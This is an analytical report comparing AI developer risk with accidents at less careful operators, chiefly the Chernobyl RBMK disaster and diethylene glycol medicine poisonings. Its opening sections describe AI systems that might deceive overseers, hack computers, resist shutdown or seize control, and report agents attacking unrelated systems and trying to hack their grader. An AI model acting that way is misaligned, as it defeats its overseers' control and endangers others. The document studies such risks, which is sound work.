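# Accidents at less careful operators in other industries, and what they suggest about AI developers

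## The argument that the least careful AI developers carry most of the risk

A few companies, called frontier developers, build some of the world's most capable AI systems. Their safety practices differ, and some people in the field think the danger comes mainly from the developers with the worst practices. Nuclear power, aviation, medicines and chemicals offer a comparison, because one organisation's failure in these industries can kill large numbers of people. The organisations that run the hazardous activity, such as power utilities, airlines and drug makers, are called operators, and some have been far more careful than others. If accidents in these industries happened mostly at careless operators, the belief about AI developers has a precedent.

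The belief starts from alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, and not goals of its own. A capable system with goals of its own might deceive the people running it, break into other computers or resist being switched off, and a capable enough one might take control away from humans altogether. The argument then runs like this:

1. Alignment is achievable, but it takes skill, time and money.
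2. Careful frontier developers put in the skill, time and money, and their systems come out aligned.
3. Other developers reach similar capability without doing so.
4. So if an AI system causes a catastrophe, it will most likely be one of theirs.

A less careful operator, or laggard, is one whose safety practice falls well below the best in its industry. Laggard risk is the part of the industry's total risk that comes from laggards, and the argument's conclusion is that in AI this part is more than half. Laggards have to be identified using evidence from before any accident. Otherwise the claim is circular, because people will assume that any operator that had a disaster was careless, and every disaster will seem to confirm the claim.

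### Who holds it

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the fullest version of this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the worst AI companies "can still be a danger to everyone", however good the practices of the best. He was optimistic about the technical work and most worried about society's rules and "the behavior of the least responsible players". His evidence was indirect. Some companies had been negligent about models that sexualise children, and he doubted that such companies would have the inclination or the ability to deal with systems that act on their own.

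Amodei (2026) states the premises about alignment most clearly in a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on "how carefully it is trained", on how well its developers can look inside it, and on whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices make the risks very small. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2026) had already warned that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

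People outside the companies have made related points. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that once some developers can build dangerous systems, more and more will be able to, and they will differ in their beliefs, values and incentives. Many may be cautious enough, but "some plausibly won't be". Carlsmith added that work on alignment takes effort away from capability, so developers who skimp on alignment could pull ahead, and the least cautious could end up owning the most powerful systems. He also noted that responsible developers often have more resources and talent, which works against this effect. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, pointed out that even if we knew how to build a safe superintelligence, we would not thereby know how to stop other people from building a rogue one. Holden Karnofsky,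 a founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, argued in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* that even if misalignment turns out not to be a problem, the least cautious people could have an "outsized effect on the future".

None of these writers quite claims that the least careful developers carry most of the risk. Carlsmith and Bengio argue that some danger remains after the careful developers have done their work, which is a much weaker claim and hard to dispute. Amodei comes closer, but he says whom he is most worried about without estimating their share of the risk. To support the stronger claim, one would need to know how safe the careful developers are and how much powerful AI the careless ones will run.

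### Doubts about the careful developers

Critics attack the second premise, that careful developers manage alignment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, labelled Amodei's position the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", the view that doing the job well with a moderate amount of caution makes the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz granted that sloppy developers can make things much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. But he considers the best current practice "still woefully inadequate" for future systems. If he is right, a careful developer with the most capable system could be as likely as any other developer to cause a catastrophe.

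Amodei himself has supplied two pieces of evidence that the risk extends to more careful developers. The first is that companies largely share their training and alignment techniques, so the techniques may fail everywhere at once. The second is an incident at OpenAI in 2026, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued against dismissing this as one company's failure, because similar though milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Yet Anthropic had just ranked first among the nine companies that outside experts graded for the Future of Life Institute's safety index, according to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. These incidents were minor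 and may be poor guides to where a catastrophe would start, but one would not expect them if care had already solved the problem.

Leading developers have an interest in saying that the danger lies with their rivals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, noted that the big American companies are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, erode their commercial edge. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered such accusations by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Alexander added that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good answer to the charge that the companies invented the danger,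 but it gives much less support to the claim that less careful firms carry most of the risk, because a researcher can think AI very dangerous without thinking that the danger comes mainly from those firms.

### Why people turn to older industries

AI has produced incidents but no catastrophe on the scale of the worst industrial accidents, so there are no AI catastrophes to count by developer. The obvious substitute is a technology with a longer record. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) documents that scholars of AI governance often compare AI with nuclear power, aviation or the internet. Researchers are increasingly trying to draw lessons from the nuclear case in particular, including lessons about what will not work for AI.

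People draw different lessons from the same disasters. A commentary in Just Security, a forum on law and security policy, used them to warn of a backlash. It cited an analysis linking the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States to a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and reported that countries were over 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl. If so, careful operators have a commercial reason to worry about careless ones, since the public may punish them all. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) instead concludes that organisations should give safety staff senior posts, reward people who are pathologically critical, and examine near misses honestly. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) predicts that AI safety, like the safety of every other hazardous technology, will come more from governing the people and institutions around the machine than from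 perfecting the machine.

The history of other industries also gives reasons to doubt that the least careful AI developers carry most of the risk. Carlsmith noted that drug companies compete hard and gain a lot from being first, yet there has been no race to the bottom on drug safety, possibly because markets, regulators and courts have raised minimum safety standards far enough. He rightly treated the outcome in any given industry as an empirical question.

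As a precedent for AI, then, the history has to answer three separate questions:

- Did catastrophes concentrate at less careful operators?
- Did the leaders' safety standards spread to the others?
- Does either finding carry over to AI?

Whether catastrophes concentrated at the least careful operators is a separate question from whether safety standards later spread through the industry. Catastrophes may have concentrated at those operators until good standards spread, in which case the danger was real but temporary. They may also have continued at the best operators after standards spread, which would be evidence against the idea that care is enough.

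The spread of standards matters a great deal to Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy safety methods once somebody publishes them. To push them to do so, Amodei said, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He reported that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterwards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Adopting a document takes little effort, though, and the older industries offer a chance to see how often companies that did so also changed their practice.

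### Rates, shares and harm

"Most of the risk" is a claim about quantities. Exposure is the amount of hazardous activity: flights, reactor-years, doses sold, AI systems run. The accident rate is accidents divided by exposure. Severity is the harm an average accident does. For any group of operators,

*expected accidents = exposure × accident rate*

*expected harm = exposure × accident rate × average severity*

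A group's share of accidents is its expected accidents divided by the whole industry's. A group can have by far the worst accident rate and still have a minority of the accidents if it does little of the activity. Suppose careless airlines fly 5 million of the world's 100 million flights and crash ten times per million flights, while careful airlines fly the other 95 million and crash once per million. The careless airlines have 50 crashes and the careful ones 95. A passenger is safer on a careful airline, but careful airlines still have about two thirds of the crashes. The careless airlines would have most of the crashes only if their rate were more than 19 times the careful airlines' rate.

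Severity can reverse the result. If a crash at a careless airline kills three times as many people on average, those airlines account for about 61 percent of the deaths with 34 percent of the crashes. The careless airlines' share of crashes can also rise without any change in their own safety. If the careful airlines cut their rate to one crash per five million flights, they would have 19 crashes, and the careless airlines would then have most of the total. A high share for the careless airlines may therefore result from their own very poor safety or from large improvements at the careful ones.

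The severity of an AI accident depends heavily on the model's capability. A reckless developer whose models are weak and little used could have a very high accident rate and still add almost nothing to the risk of catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on its third premise, that others reach *similar* capability. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, a group's share of the risk can be read as the chance that the group causes the first one. That chance equals the group's share of expected catastrophes if accidents are independent and occur at steady rates, but accidents would not be independent if developers shared alignment techniques.

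### Why an operator lags

Operators fall behind because they do not know the safer practice, cannot afford it, or are not made to adopt it, and each reason calls for a different remedy. Carlsmith gives similar reasons why some AI developers will be incautious. Some will be overconfident that their systems are aligned, some will find that alignment work uses resources they need to keep up, and some will operate where customers, regulators and courts put no pressure on them.

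*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the term "safety tax" for whatever a developer must give up, in money or otherwise, to make a system safe. A higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to avoid it. Never building anything better than the AI of 2010 would be safe, for instance, but developers would have to give up so much that many would refuse. The paper groups developers who are unwilling to accept the tax with those who are unable to, but for a comparison with older industries it is better to separate them. An airline that cannot afford proper pilot training needs money or cheaper training, whereas one that can afford it but refuses to provide it needs an inspector with the power to ground it.

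Recent testimony suggests that a lack of compulsion explains AI developers' carelessness better than ignorance does. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky said that too many developers want to race, rejecting the common picture in which all of them would like to slow down but feel forced to race. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If that is right, publishing safety research will help less than its publishers hope. But some developers may not have known how to use the existing methods, so ignorance may still explain some of these incidents.

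Older industries offer several kinds of evidence, each with different uses. An accident investigation can show how an accident happened, for example by tracing an explosion back through a badly run test to a design flaw that managers knew about. But it covers only one accident, so it cannot show how many equally careless operators had no accident. A paired comparison looks at two operators that faced the same hazard, so a difference in outcome points to the operator rather than the technology or the weather. With only two cases, though, luck could explain much of the difference. Accident statistics show how often accidents happen, which any claim about "most" of the risk depends on. But they require many accidents, so they work best for ordinary crashes and worst for the rare catastrophes that people in AI care about.

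## Chernobyl and the RBMK reactor: what the investigations found

The worst accident in the history of civil nuclear power destroyed Unit 4 of the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The unit's reactor was an RBMK, a type that only the USSR built. The Soviet government told the world that the station's staff had broken one rule after another, which at first made the accident look like the result of careless operation. Later investigators put far more of the blame on the reactor and on the people who had designed it, approved it and kept quiet about its faults.

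The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gave its first account of the accident's causes in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1. It revised that account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, which reprints two Soviet studies from 1991. One came from a commission under N. A. Shteynberg, working for the state safety regulator. The other came from a group under A. A. Abagyan, whose members included the heads of the two institutes responsible for the reactor's design.

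### Steam, fuel and the void coefficient

The core of an RBMK was a stack of graphite 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across, with about 1,660 vertical tubes of uranium fuel running through it. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which split more atoms. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium. Water flowing up the tubes carried away the heat and boiled, and the steam drove the turbines.

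Engineers call the steam bubbles voids. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does, so when water in an RBMK turned to steam, more neutrons remained. The graphite kept slowing them, so the reaction strengthened. In most Western reactors, water also slows the neutrons, so losing it weakens the reaction.

Reactivity measures whether a chain reaction is growing (positive) or dying away (negative), and the void coefficient measures what steam does to it:

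*void coefficient = change in reactivity ÷ change in the steam fraction of the coolant*

If the coefficient is positive, a rise in power makes more steam, which raises the power further. The danger depends on β, the small fraction of neutrons that are released with a delay. These neutrons normally keep the reaction slow enough to control. Once reactivity exceeds β, the reaction grows even without the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply within a second.

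The coefficient went from negative to positive as the fuel aged. A fresh core was so reactive that the staff loaded about 240 extra absorbers along with the fuel, and at that stage losing all the water would have reduced reactivity by about 2β. As the fuel burned, they replaced the absorbers with more fuel. Water then accounted for a larger share of the remaining absorption, and losing all of it would have added 4 to 5β. By April 1986 Unit 4 had one extra absorber left. The designers had accepted a high positive coefficient because burning the fuel for longer was cheaper. They had also calculated that a reactor that lost all its water would shut itself down, but calculations from 1980 onwards showed the opposite.

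Hot fuel absorbs more neutrons than cool fuel, and at high power this effect was strong enough to offset the steam effect. At low power it was not, because the same small rise in power produced a much larger volume of steam. The Shteynberg commission found no measurements or calculations of the void coefficient below half power, and the designers had set no minimum operating power.

### Rods that first added reactivity

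Operators controlled the reaction with 211 rods that absorbed neutrons. Most rods had 4.5 metres of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so it was used to keep water out of the channel when the absorber was raised. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water both above and below it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the water below, so inserting the rod first increased reactivity at the bottom of the core. The core was so tall that its top and bottom could behave almost like two separate reactors, and a surge at the bottom could continue while the absorbers were still near the top.

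The control rods stayed near the top for some time because they moved at 0.4 metres per second through narrow, water-filled channels and took 18 seconds to insert fully.

The danger depended on how many rods were already in the core. The operating reactivity margin measures this as the equivalent number of fully inserted standard rods. Calculations after the accident showed that an emergency shutdown would strongly reduce reactivity at a margin of about 30. At a margin of 15, it would remove less than β of reactivity in the first six seconds, and at 7 it would add reactivity for the first eight seconds.

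The operating rules required a margin of at least 26 to 30 rods during steady running at full power, the chief engineer's permission to go below 26, and immediate shutdown at 15. But operators had no dial showing the margin. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk calculated it from about 4,000 inputs, which took 10 to 15 minutes according to INSAG. A low result did not trigger an alarm or automatic shutdown. The staff believed the margin was there to help them spread power evenly through the core, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

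### The night of 26 April

The staff planned to run a test during Unit 4's scheduled shutdown for maintenance. If a station loses its outside electricity supply, its backup diesel generators need time to start. The designers hoped that a turbine still spinning without steam could power the pumps in the meantime. Earlier tests at the station had given unsatisfactory results. The Shteynberg commission thought this test should be done before a reactor enters service, but Unit 4 had started up in December 1983 without it.

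The plan called for running the test at 700 megawatts of heat, compared with 3,200 at full power. The staff began reducing power at 01:06 on 25 April and reached half power before 04:00. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. The controller of the Kiev electricity grid then asked them to keep generating, so they ran the reactor at half power until 23:10 with the emergency cooling off. Malko points out in *The Chernobyl Reactor* that the delay also left the test to a shift that had not expected to run it.

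At 00:28, while an operator was switching between control systems, power fell from about 500 megawatts to 30. The investigators never established why. After a fall in power, xenon builds up in a reactor. This by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and slows the reaction, so the staff had to pull out more control rods to raise the power again. By 01:03 they had steadied it at 200 megawatts and decided to run the test at that level. According to Malko, the operators wanted to shut down, but Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, forced them to raise the power. Dyatlov, writing in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, described the drop as unremarkable and said that no rule prevented them from raising the power again.

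With eight main pumps running instead of the usual six and the reactor at low power, water was entering the core only about 3°C below boiling, so a small rise in power could fill the bottom of the core with steam. At 01:22:30 the computer stored a snapshot of the reactor. After the accident, engineers at another station used it to calculate that the margin had been about 8 rods, a figure nobody in the control room had at the time.

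The test began at 01:23:04. For 36 seconds the instruments showed no need to intervene. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the control rods started to move down. Three seconds later alarms signalled that power was too high and rising too fast. At 01:23:49 a signal indicated that a fuel tube had burst. The log for 01:24 records severe shocks and rods that had stopped short of the bottom.

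The Shteynberg commission reconstructed the likely sequence. The descending graphite caused a power surge at the bottom of the core. Some fuel broke up and produced a burst of steam on contact with water. The void effect then spread the surge through the whole core. The space around the core could withstand two tubes bursting at once, but more than two burst, and the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover, tearing the remaining tubes.

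Parts of the account remain uncertain. The Abagyan group's three computer models of the surge put its peak anywhere from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting power, and none reproduced the alarms at three seconds. The Shteynberg commission could not find out why the operator pressed the button. Dyatlov remembered a quiet room and a routine end to the test, while Malko thinks the operator must have seen the power climbing. INSAG declined to choose a trigger, reasoning that several faults could each have started the same accident. That is a reasonable position on the question of who was careless, because a shutdown button that can speed up a reactor is a grave fault whether or not it caused this explosion.

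### Ten years of warnings

The first RBMK, Leningrad Unit 1, had an accident on 30 November 1975 that released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one fuel tube. A commission that a Soviet ministry set up in May 1976 seems to have disagreed, because its recommendations were about the reactor's behaviour. According to the resolution that created the commission, the emergency system had to stop the reaction quickly enough to overcome the reactivity that steam would add, and the Kurchatov Institute, the project's scientific manager, called for an additional, faster system. Nobody installed this faster system until after the Chernobyl accident.

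The authorities did make some changes. Dyatlov dates the 15-rod minimum to this accident. They also raised the share of uranium-235 in the fuel from 1.8 to 2 percent and added automatic controls for local power. Richer fuel allows more absorbers, which lower the void coefficient, but at 2 percent the coefficient still climbed back to about 5β as the fuel burned. According to Malko, experiments in the late 1970s showed that 2.4 percent fuel and about 80 permanent absorbers would solve the problem. The reactors received both only after 1986. The authorities gave operators the new rule but not the reason for it, and INSAG found that the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident.

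In 1982, fuel failed in Unit 1 at Chernobyl. INSAG saw this failure and the Leningrad accident as signs of major weaknesses in RBMKs, and concluded that the two had led to very limited changes at most.

The third warning concerned the very fault that probably destroyed Unit 4. In November and December 1983, engineers starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina, in Lithuania, found that inserting the rods could add reactivity. Engineers starting up Chernobyl Unit 4 found the same thing in the same weeks. The documents that the Shteynberg commission collected show what happened next:

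- On 23 December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might add reactivity, and that closer analysis would probably reveal "other dangerous situations".
- On 2 February 1984 the design institute wrote about the effect. It told other organisations and every RBMK station that it intended to limit the number of fully raised rods to 150 and to keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core.
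- Nobody imposed the limit, changed the operating rules or explained the danger to operators. The chief designer also made none of the promised changes to the rods.

Even the promised limit was weak, because the commission calculated that a reactor could have complied with it at a margin of only 3 to 5 rods, far below the existing minimum of 15. The chief designer had proposed a better idea in 1977, which was to insert short rods from below during an emergency shutdown to offset the surge at the bottom. Most RBMKs, including Unit 4, never received this modification.

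How much the operators knew is less clear. Malko writes that RBMK operators knew of the effect, which they called the "end-rods effect", while the Shteynberg commission says they did not know that a low margin could disable the emergency shutdown. Both may be right, because operators could have known that inserting the rods caused a brief rise in power without knowing that the rise could destroy the reactor. Specialists misjudged the effect too. A document from the chief designer's organisation attributed it to a power distribution tilted towards the bottom of the core, but on the night of the accident the distribution was tilted towards the top.

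### How the experts' verdict changed

In August 1986 Soviet scientists presented their report on the accident in Vienna, attributing it to "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by the staff. An attendee from the UKAEA, Britain's atomic energy authority, reported that some 400 experts had come and that a "satisfactory working knowledge" of the accident had emerged. INSAG, the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safety advisory group, found the Soviet explanation plausible and later admitted that it had not tried to develop alternatives. INSAG-1 criticised the reactor's positive feedback and slow shutdown, but it gave prominence to the operators' violations.

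The Soviet scientists had not told the meeting about the rods, although people at the top of the Soviet nuclear industry already knew. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who headed a group at the Kurchatov Institute studying RBMK safety, wrote to the institute's director blaming the rods and the void coefficient. He wrote to the country's leaders on 9 May. A group of experts at the power ministry reached similar conclusions that month. In June a scientific council met twice and, according to the Shteynberg commission, blamed the accident entirely on staff errors. The council's chairman was A. P. Aleksandrov, director of the Kurchatov Institute, which had been responsible for the scientific side of the reactor. Western analysts later worked out the rod effect themselves, because the published figures did not explain such a violent surge. Soviet experts first acknowledged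 the effect in 1987.

By 1992 INSAG had dropped most of the specific accusations against the staff:

| Accusation in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, against the rules | Dropped. There was no such rule, though there should have been |
| They ran all eight main pumps | Dropped in part. No rule forbade it, but the flow through some pumps was too high |
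| They disconnected the emergency cooling | Dropped as a violation. The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident. Leaving it off for 11 hours still showed a poor attitude to safety |
| They blocked the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Dropped. Procedures required this at low power, and a shutdown at that moment might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They disabled the shutdown for low water in the steam drums | Dropped. Protection at a lower water level still worked |
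| They let power fall to 30 megawatts by mistake | Dropped. The cause is unknown |
| They let the margin fall below 15 rods | Kept, and more serious than INSAG had understood in 1986 |
| They ran the test at 200 megawatts instead of 700 | Kept. They changed the plan on the spot when they should have stopped |

The Shteynberg commission was slightly stricter in its count, listing four violations of the operating rules: the low margin, the disconnected cooling, a water-level setting that the staff had failed to change, and the excessive pump flow. It thought that only the low margin had contributed to the explosion.

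INSAG-7 shifted the emphasis towards the reactor's design, the regulation of the industry and the failure to pass on lessons. It still called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged", and criticised the improvised test most harshly. Dyatlov, who had drawn up the test programme, rejected this compromise. He had suffered burns and a very high radiation dose in the accident, and then spent almost four years in prison. In Nuclear Engineering International he called the design the "sole reason" for the accident. He conceded that the staff had overlooked the falling margin, but said that they had no instrument to show it and that in a reactor that met the Soviet rules the worst result would have been an unplanned shutdown. He added that RBMKs had often been in a similar condition without anyone realising.

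The regulator's own commission gives Dyatlov considerable support, though he had every reason to blame the designers. It described how an RBMK could have reached almost the same state without anyone making a mistake. If an automatic system cut a reactor from full power to 200 or 300 megawatts, xenon could bring the margin below 15 rods within about an hour, and shutting down after that could have set off the same explosion. But calling the design the "sole reason" for the accident goes too far. The staff knew the limit was 15 rods, whatever they thought it was for. INSAG also pointed out that with nearly all the rods fully raised, even properly designed rods would have acted too late. And the Shteynberg commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts, although nobody had done the calculations to check.

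### Who was the less careful party?

Chernobyl's staff do not seem to have been worse than those at other Soviet power stations. Psychologists from a Soviet nuclear ministry laboratory compared the two groups, and the Shteynberg commission summed up the result as "no better, but no worse". INSAG assumed that practices at Chernobyl were typical. An observer in 1985 would therefore have had little reason to consider it the least careful Soviet station.

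The case against the designers is much stronger, and it rests on documents that predate the accident. The 1965 draft design had rods with absorbers that covered the full 7 metres of the core, and 68 of those rods were for emergencies. The final version had 5-metre absorbers and 21 emergency rods. The Shteynberg commission found that Unit 4 breached nine articles of the 1974 Soviet nuclear safety regulations. None of these breaches appeared in the design papers, so nobody worked out how to compensate for them. The Abagyan group, which included the head of the design institute, wrote that the reactor followed the standards of the late 1960s and early 1970s and that the authorities had approved it in the normal way. The group was right about the approval, but the commission's finding on compliance deserves more weight because the commission went through the regulations article by article and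 the group did not.

Approval also meant little, because until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the Ministry for Intermediate Sized Machinery, which was responsible for the reactor's design. The state had chosen the RBMK for Chernobyl from three options because the equipment was easier to get, even though the planning documents rated it worst on engineering and economic grounds. Responsibility was so scattered that, in the commission's view, the USSR had no operating organisation in the international sense, meaning a body with both the duty and the power to keep a station safe.

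The less careful operator at Chernobyl was therefore the Soviet nuclear programme as a whole. This makes the case a better precedent for a whole country falling behind others than for one reckless company among careful ones. The strongest evidence that the USSR had fallen behind is what it failed to learn from abroad. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, the American industry made far-reaching changes. The head of the IAEA wrote in the foreword to INSAG-7 that the USSR had not acted on the lessons in three areas: studying operating experience systematically, strengthening management and training at the stations, and designing controls around the people who use them. All three failures were present at Chernobyl: warnings had been forgotten, operators did not know what the margin was for, and a vital figure took many minutes to arrive from a computer 50 metres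 away. Other countries had also developed the principle of surrounding a reactor with several independent barriers, including a containment shell, in the 1960s and 1970s, but the USSR had ignored it. The Shteynberg commission doubted that anyone could say how much a shell would have helped.

In 1986, INSAG-1 coined the term "safety culture" for the habits and priorities that make an organisation put safety first. It criticised mainly the people running the station for lacking them. By 1992 INSAG had extended the criticism to the designers, builders, ministries and regulators, and traced a good safety culture back to a country's laws. The term is useful, but it is easy to misuse in hindsight. The breached regulations and unanswered letters are better evidence, because an inspector could have found them in 1985, before the accident.

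### Ignorance, cost or lack of compulsion

All three reasons for lagging played some part. The operators did not know about the faults. The designers knew of each fault but had not worked out the faults' combined effect, partly because Soviet computers were outdated and realistic three-dimensional models of the core became available only shortly before the accident. Many of those who knew about the fault in the control rods assumed that the conditions in which it was dangerous would never occur.

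Cost mattered too, though the programme's priorities mattered more than any shortage of money. The designers wanted cheap fuel and steady output. They built an emergency system that in most cases would lower the power gradually instead of stopping the reactor, because the grid depended on these stations. Bonuses and penalties pushed the staff to meet production targets. But the programme could afford the remedies, and within six weeks of the accident it had announced more absorbers, a much higher minimum margin and a change to keep the rods 1.2 metres inside the core, which removed most of the water beneath them.

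The biggest factor was that nobody with power over the designers enforced the USSR's written rules, which already prohibited a shutdown system like this one. This also explains much of the operators' ignorance, because the designers faced no penalty for keeping a dangerous fault to themselves, or for mentioning it in a letter and then dropping the matter. Sending the station more technical literature would not have helped much, because the literature left out the essential facts. A regulator outside the ministry with the power to close reactors might have helped a great deal.

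### One explosion and fifteen reactors

Even investigations this detailed are of little use for estimating how often to expect such accidents. Fifteen RBMKs were running in the USSR in 1986, nearly all of them close copies of the first, and Malko writes that a similar accident could have happened at any station that had them. The other fourteen did not explode, though investigators would have found almost the same faults, similar staff and the same weak regulator at any of them.

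One catastrophe is too little evidence to show how much more dangerous RBMKs and related reactors were than others. By 1991 the USSR had accumulated over 580 reactor-years with them, which gives a rate of roughly 1.7 catastrophes per thousand reactor-years. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 23,000 reactor-years to about one in 100. The total also mixes older and smaller reactors with RBMKs, and includes years after the improvements of 1986.

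The fifteen reactors shared the same design and hidden faults, so their safety records would tend to be good or bad together. Amodei has warned that AI developers that rely on the same alignment techniques could be in the same position.

The Soviet government told the world in 1986 that the accident had required an extremely improbable chain of errors, but Volkov concluded a year later that an accident of this kind had been inevitable.

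## Poisoned and contaminated medicines: what the investigations found

One kind of medicine poisoning has recurred for almost ninety years, so it can show, as the single explosion at Chernobyl cannot, whether an industry's laggards go on having the same accident after everyone knows the cause. The poison is diethylene glycol (DEG), an industrial solvent found in antifreeze and brake fluid. The first outbreak, in 1937, killed more than a hundred Americans. *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children* (Barrow, Bittaye and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 15 major outbreaks since then, with thousands of deaths across six continents.

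### How the solvent gets into medicine

Many drugs dissolve poorly in water, so makers of liquid medicines often use propylene glycol or glycerin, which are safe in the usual amounts. Diethylene glycol (DEG) is clear, colourless and sweet like both of them, but costs less. The body turns it into acids, one of which kills kidney cells. A poisoned child vomits and then stops passing urine. Parents easily mistake the first symptoms for the illness they are treating, and give more syrup.

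*Rapid screening of ethylene glycol and diethylene glycol in raw materials* (Arman, Legge and colleagues, 2025) describes two main routes to contamination. In the first, a barrel labelled as propylene glycol or glycerin holds diethylene glycol or the equally poisonous ethylene glycol, through a mistake or fraud. In the second, a drug maker saves money by buying industrial-grade solvent, which contains much more of these impurities than the pharmaceutical grade. Long supply chains make both more likely, because traders repack the liquid and pass along a certificate of its contents, which the drug maker may simply trust.

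The safeguard is to test every barrel before using it. Regulators allow at most 0.1 percent DEG or ethylene glycol. The standard test is gas chromatography, which separates the substances in a vaporised sample and measures how much of each is present. The instrument costs tens of thousands of dollars, but a company can send samples to an outside laboratory, typically for between tens of dollars and a few hundred. Thin-layer chromatography, which separates substances on a coated plate, is cheaper, but it needs a skilled technician and hazardous chemicals, and it has missed contamination in cough syrup.

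Testing adds little to the price of a bottle. Suppose a 60-millilitre bottle contains 30 grams of solvent, which is a lot. A 215-kilogram drum is then enough for about 7,000 bottles, so a $100 test of each drum adds about 1.4 cents per bottle.

Arman and colleagues also tried disposable strips used to check saliva or breast milk for alcohol. The strips could distinguish ethylene glycol from the safe solvents within two minutes, and detected as little as 0.5 percent of it in propylene glycol. They barely reacted to DEG, but disposable breathalysers could tell pure DEG from the safe solvents. Neither test is sensitive enough to enforce a 0.1 percent limit, though contaminated barrels are often far above it. Indonesian officials found up to 99 percent ethylene glycol in barrels labelled as propylene glycol, and Springer Medicine reports that suspect drums in Pakistan contained up to 100 percent.

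### From Tennessee to Tashkent

The drug in the first outbreak came from S. E. Massengill, a Tennessee company that wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chief chemist chose DEG as the solvent, so no mislabelled barrel was involved. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell of its Elixir Sulfanilamide but never tested whether it was poisonous. DEG had been on sale as a solvent only since 1928, according to *Neurological Manifestation of Recreational Fatal and Near-Fatal Diethylene Glycol Poisonings*, but a search of the medical literature would already have turned up evidence of its toxicity.

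No American law required a safety test. Officials could seize the product only because its name was misleading, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The United States has had no comparable DEG outbreak since, but other countries have. *Diethylene glycol*, a review of the hazard in combination medicines, lists outbreaks in Argentina, Bangladesh, India and Nigeria between 1990 and 1998 alone.

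| Outbreak | Maker of the medicine | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1937 | S. E. Massengill | 105 to 107 |
| Haiti, 1995–96 | Pharval | At least 85 |
| Panama, 2006 | A laboratory of the state social security fund | At least 78 |
| The Gambia, 2022 | Maiden Pharmaceuticals, India | 66 to 70 |
| Indonesia, 2022 | Several, including Afi Farma | About 200 |
| Uzbekistan, 2022 | Marion Biotech, India | 68 |
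| India, 2025 | Sresan Pharmaceutical | About 26 |

In Haiti and Panama, the poison, diethylene glycol (DEG), was sold as glycerin and came from China through European traders. After the Panama deaths, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) urged companies in 2007 to test every lot of glycerin for DEG, and the American drug standards soon made this part of the basic identity test. People have known for more than 80 years that DEG kills, but explicit instructions to check every lot are much more recent.

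In The Gambia, 82 children developed kidney failure in the summer of 2022 after four syrups from Maiden reached the country. Barrow and colleagues report that 66 died, while Arman and colleagues report 70 deaths. The health ministry firmly attributed only 22 to the syrups, because it often lacked proof of what a child had taken. About 30 percent of the children known to have taken the syrups did not develop kidney failure, which suggests that milder contamination could go unnoticed.

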